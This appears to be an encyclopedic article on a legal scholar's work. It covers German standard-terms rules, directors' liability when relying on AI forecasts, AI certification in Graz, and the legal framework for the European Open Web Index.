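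The digital rules, in sections 327 onwards of the BGB, came into force in 2022 and implement an EU directive. They apply when a business supplies a consumer with digital content or services, such as a film, an app or online storage, in exchange for money or, in many cases, personal data. The business must supply a product that works as it should and provide the updates needed to keep it that way.

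These rules restrict what a company can write into its standard terms. For a continuing service, section 327r allows changes beyond those needed to keep the product in conformity with the contract only if the contract permits them and states a valid reason. The change must also cost the consumer nothing extra, and the provider must give clear notice of it. A clause that lets an online storage provider reduce customers' storage space whenever it likes fails because it gives no reason. A court can therefore rely on a specific rule as well as the general test in section 307. Between two businesses, the general test remains the main control.

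## Artificial intelligence, responsibility and open web search

Wendland's published work on AI comes from Smart Regulation, a research group at the University of Graz. The group's lawyers, economists, social scientists, theologians and natural scientists study how to regulate well, and AI is one of their main subjects.

He co-edited two volumes of papers from the group's conferences. Wendland, Eisenberger and Niemann (2023), in *Smart Regulation*, collected papers from an October 2021 symposium on theory and evidence in policy, with sections on health, tax, competition law and company management. Niemann, Wendland and Zollner (2024), in *Smart Regulation*, collected papers on how large, quickly available data sets affect research, ethics and marketing. The title of Wendland's chair includes AI law in the 2024 volume but not in the 2023 one.

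Wendland, Anna Polzer and Stefan Thalmann, who heads the Business Analytics and Data Science-Center at Graz, wrote a short chapter on certifying AI for the 2023 volume. It is Wendland's main known publication on liability for decisions made with AI, and university reports describe his other views on the subject. He probably wrote the legal part of the chapter, since it closely matches what he told the university in 2021. He wrote no chapter for the 2024 volume.

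### Why an AI forecast can make directors liable

Before the 2021 symposium, Wendland told the University of Graz that AI could help directors, supervisory boards and politicians by finding patterns in data that nobody had yet used. But people generally cannot trace how the system reached its result. If its forecast is wrong, those who relied on it may be liable. He concluded that the system must explain its advice and that a person must make the decision.

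The 2023 chapter explains why tracing the result is so hard. Programmers write the rules of conventional software, so testers can check them part by part, whereas a machine-learning system derives its rules from examples, and those rules may be unknown to anyone. For instance, a system for recognising skin cancer can learn to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy. It may then do well on test photographs where rulers also appear beside malignant lesions, but fail in a clinic.

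The legal argument is based on Austrian company law. Directors must take the care expected of a conscientious manager, whatever their own knowledge and ability. The business judgement rule gives them wide discretion if they act on adequate information and for the good of the company, so a bad outcome alone does not make them liable. But it is unsettled when information from an AI system counts as adequate, and whether directors must check that the system's forecast is plausible.

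Wendland and colleagues also suggest that directors may have a duty to use AI if it would greatly improve the information available for a decision, and that they could be at fault for ignoring it.

They conclude that directors can safely rely on such systems only if the systems are explainable, meaning they show which factors led to their output. In medicine, software can highlight the part of an X-ray that influenced its diagnosis, but they knew of no comparable method for business strategy, where a forecast is only one of many things a board has to weigh.

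### A board considers a merger

Suppose the board of an Austrian company that makes ski lifts wants to take over a smaller rival for €200 million and merge the two businesses. An AI system forecasts savings of €30 million a year, which would recover the price in under seven years. The directors cannot see how the system arrived at this figure, but they approve the merger. The savings turn out to be €10 million a year, so recovering the price will take 20 years, and the company sues the directors. A court would ask whether the directors could reasonably have believed they had enough information. They would find this hard to show if all they had was the system's figure.

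Suppose the system also shows that €20 million of the forecast savings comes from closing the rival's factory. The directors know that an agreement with the workforce keeps the factory open for ten years. They cut the forecast to €10 million and can negotiate a lower price or abandon the merger. If they go ahead because they want the rival's patents, they can record that reason. If the merger disappoints, they can then show what they knew and why they decided as they did.

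The explanation shows that the forecast depends on closing the factory, but not whether the company can close it. It is useful here only because the directors know about the agreement. Wendland and colleagues describe the results of explainable AI as hints that people have to interpret, and consider it unclear how these could give directors enough legal certainty. They want common industry standards, based on what company law requires a board to check.

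The directors could also have found the error without an explanation, for example by having their finance department estimate the savings separately. This casts doubt on the claim that explainability is indispensable.

Florian Möslein, a legal scholar who responded to the chapter in the same volume, is less demanding. He argues that under German law directors must keep the final decision and understand in principle how the technology works, but that the law cannot require them to give up self-learning systems altogether. He agrees with other scholars that a board's inability to see inside a machine does not justify treating delegation to machines differently from delegation to employees, whose thinking the board cannot see either.

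Möslein suggests borrowing from the rules on algorithmic trading. Directors would not be liable for a single wrong output if they made sure that the system worked reliably and lawfully, understood its basic operation and kept proper records. On this approach, the ski-lift company's board might avoid liability without a detailed explanation of the €30 million, but it would still need good reason to trust the system with forecasts of this kind. Möslein also notes that the comparison with employees is limited because an AI system, unlike an employee, has no legal or contractual duties.

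### Accountability and human rationality

In 2021 Wendland made two claims that are easily confused. The first is that real people must take responsibility for their decisions, and this does not depend on how capable AI is. Austrian and German law do not treat AI systems as legal persons, so a board that left a merger decision to an AI system with excellent forecasts would still have to answer for choosing and supervising it.

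The other claim is that AI can never replace human rationality and can only prepare decisions. This claim about ability looks much weaker in 2026 than it did in 2021. Proving a mathematical theorem is one of the clearest examples of rational thought, and AI systems now prove new ones, in some cases with a computer checking every step.

A merger decision is harder to test than a proof, because no computer can check the answer and the result may take years to appear. This makes it harder to show that AI can match a good board at such decisions, and Wendland's claim may still hold for some of them. But the difficulty of testing is no reason to think the claim will always hold.

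He may instead have meant that only a being who can take responsibility can truly decide. AI's progress would not refute that, but the claim would add little to the one about accountability. In a later podcast for the University of Graz, he compared AI to human intuition, which also produces answers without showing the steps. The comparison fits a forecasting system that returns only a number, but it fits current language models less well because they can give reasons, although those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

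### Certifying AI systems

Certification would let a company rely partly on someone else's examination of a system. The 2023 chapter describes three ways to conduct that examination. Examiners can assess how the developers built the system, including whether they looked for bias at each stage. They can check the documentation of its purpose, design and training data. Or they can study the model itself with explainable AI.

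A system that keeps learning after its release is especially difficult to document. A complete record would have to include every version and the raw data that changed it, which soon becomes too costly or technically impossible. A certificate could also go out of date as the system changes.

A plan for wider certification began in Graz in 2021. Know-Center's *360° Certification for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) announced a partnership between the AI research centre Know-Center, the testing company SGS, Graz's technical university and the University of Graz. The partners wanted to examine data, algorithms, cybersecurity, development processes, ethics and law together. This matters because a system can be accurate but unfair, or fair but easy to hack.

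Four companies, including the chipmaker NXP and the energy supplier Energie Steiermark, were to provide test cases. The University of Graz was to contribute expertise in ethics and law through the centre that Thalmann heads. The announcement does not mention Wendland, and it is unclear whether the partners ever certified a system.

Further evidence comes from the 2023 chapter, which describes an AI system that uses cameras to monitor the sterile area where a drug manufacturer fills medicines. The system detects when staff intervene in the automated process and classifies how critical each intervention is. Accuracy figures alone could not show whether it relied on the right part of the image, so experts examined the areas that had influenced its decisions and confirmed that irrelevant background details had not.

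The chapter does not name the manufacturer, but the project it describes may be the one in a University of Graz report on work with the healthcare company Fresenius Kabi Austria. In that project, AI checked whether medicines met quality criteria or had to be thrown away. Thalmann's group, not Wendland, carried out the study, using explanation tools and testing the system on artificial special cases.

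The university presented the Fresenius Kabi study as the first certification of AI in a pharmaceutical setting. In the same report, it explained that no certification procedure existed at the time, apart from a draft EU regulation, so the result is better understood as a successful validation than as an official certificate. The study is good evidence that explanations help when experts can see where the system should focus. It provides little evidence about merger forecasts, because nobody can identify the right focus for those in advance.

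### Clinical AI

Wendland returned to medical AI in a lecture at the Medical University of Graz on 28 October 2025. According to the University of Oldenburg, he discussed how hospitals can move AI from protected trials into everyday use under the EU's Medical Device Regulation and AI Act. His topics included risk classification, data quality, transparency and keeping systems compliant in operation.

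When Wendland spoke, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Medical devices usually fall under the later date. Hospitals and manufacturers therefore have more time to prepare, but the Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

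### A legal framework for the Open Web Index

Wendland's largest project in technology law concerns the European Open Web Index. OpenWebSearch.eu's *Towards a European Web Data Infrastructure* (2025) explains that search engines and AI chatbots both need a structured, constantly updated index to find information on the web. The largest indexes belong to a few companies, mostly outside Europe. A public index would let smaller European companies and researchers build services without crawling the whole web themselves.

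The index copies pages from all over the world and stores them in several European countries, which raises legal problems that a single website does not have. Wendland's project, LISA, was one of several that OpenWebSearch.eu selected in 2023 to work on them. OpenWebSearch.eu's *First third-party partners finalise their projects to bolster Open Web Search* describes two others with much the same subject. LOREN studied the legal limits on crawling and sharing web data, and ALMASTIC reviewed 50 pieces of EU legislation.

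The LISA team defined illegal content, the operators' duties and the requirements for removing material, and drafted a user agreement. The project received extra funding to work on licences until March 2025. The resulting white paper, *A Legal Framework for the Development and Operation of an Open Web Search Index* (Wendland, 2026), was published on 29 January 2026. Its approach, "compliance by design", is to build legal safeguards into the index from the start.

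The white paper contains a matrix of applicable laws and a register of legal risks. Its operating rules cover illegal content, personal data, intellectual property and the sharing of the index. Wendland also recommends that several organisations run the index together and that a steward acting in the public interest oversee it.

### One page in the index

Suppose a Canadian astronomy club's web page contains the mobile number of Maria, a member who lives in Vienna, and the full text of a short story by a living French author. The crawler copies the page, and data centres in Germany and Finland store it.

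The operators first need to know which laws apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers Maria's number because the operators are based in the EU, even though the club's server is in Canada. Which copyright law applies generally depends on where the copying happens, so German law applies to the copy in Germany and Finnish law to the one in Finland. A matrix helps because one page can fall under several laws. In a risk register, the number and the story would be separate entries, since they could harm different people and need different safeguards.

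The white paper's rules on illegal content follow the EU's Digital Services Act. The operators do not have to search every page for illegal material, but they need a procedure for receiving and acting on complaints. If the French author complains about the story, the operators must investigate. It is less clear which of the Act's duties apply to an index, because the Act defines a search engine as a service that answers users' queries and does not mention indexing. The Open Web Index mainly supplies data to other services that answer queries.

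Under the GDPR, the operators need a lawful basis for storing Maria's number. They cannot ask everyone on the web for consent, so they would probably have to rely on a legitimate or public interest. They must also keep no more personal data than they need. People can find an astronomy club without a member's mobile number, so the safest course is to filter it out before storing the page. If they store the number anyway, Maria can object to its use or ask the operators to delete it.

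EU copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Research organisations can copy works to mine them for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and a contract cannot take this right away. Anyone else, including a company, can copy works for mining unless the copyright owner has reserved that right.

Morrison Foerster's *To Scrape or Not to Scrape?* describes a 2024 case in which a photographer sued LAION, a non-profit association that had copied his pictures to create a data set for AI training. The Hamburg Regional Court, ruling at first instance, applied the research exception and dismissed the claim because LAION had copied the pictures for non-commercial research.

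Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes a protocol with separate signals for search indexing and AI training, so website owners could allow indexing but reserve their rights against AI training. An index that supplies both search engines and AI developers would have to pass these signals on to its users.

But the club may have posted the story without the author's permission, in which case its failure to reserve any rights does not show that the author agreed to anything. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, warns that EU law does not make clear whether researchers must check where freely accessible works came from. An index of this size has too many pages to check by hand.

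Sharing the index creates a further problem, because a right to copy the story for analysis does not automatically include a right to pass the whole text on to others. OpenWebSearch.eu's *Open Web Index Licence (OWIL)* (2024) includes the plain text of web pages in the data that users can download. The licence makes users responsible for following the owners' terms and getting any permission they need. This may protect the operators against their users, but it does not bind the French author, who never agreed to it.

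Deleting the page from the index would not delete copies that users have already downloaded. Version 1.0 of the licence requires users to destroy all their data when the licence ends, and to confirm this within seven days, but has no specific rule for removing a single page. Wendland's white paper fills this gap with version control, audits and "takedown propagation", under which removals also reach later copies. If a developer has already trained an AI model on the page, deleting the stored copy will not change the model.

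### The licence as standard terms

The licence is itself a set of standard terms, the subject of Wendland's 2019 monograph. German law governs it, and it limits the operators' liability to what the user has paid, which is zero for someone who uses the index free of charge. The clause applies only as far as the law allows, but as in the Munich case on time limits, such a general reservation may not make it valid. A court might therefore strike down the limit, much as it would the machine builder's cap, although German law often sets a lower standard for people who provide something free of charge.

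According to OpenWebSearch.eu's *Update from OWS.EU partner projects*, ALMASTIC helped to draft the first version of the licence. Wendland's part in its wording is not established, so it does not follow that he drafted a clause his own theory would reject. His white paper includes the licence in a system with separate tiers for different uses.

### From research to commercial use

The EU-funded project ended in 2026 with a working pilot. Its crawler had covered about 39 billion web addresses in 185 languages, according to OpenWebSearch.eu. The index is still smaller than commercial ones and, for now, open only for research. The project attributes this restriction to regulatory and licensing problems, and wants the EU to clarify the law before companies use the index commercially.

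Wendland's framework has therefore not removed the main legal obstacle. In OpenWebSearch.eu's *Remaining active* (2026), the project's successor initiative says it told the European Commission that crawled data inevitably contains copyrighted works, and that building and sharing the index risks liability. Good procedures can reduce that risk, but only legislators or courts can settle how far the copyright exceptions go. Until they do, a university can study the astronomy club's page in the index, but a start-up cannot use it to build a commercial chatbot.
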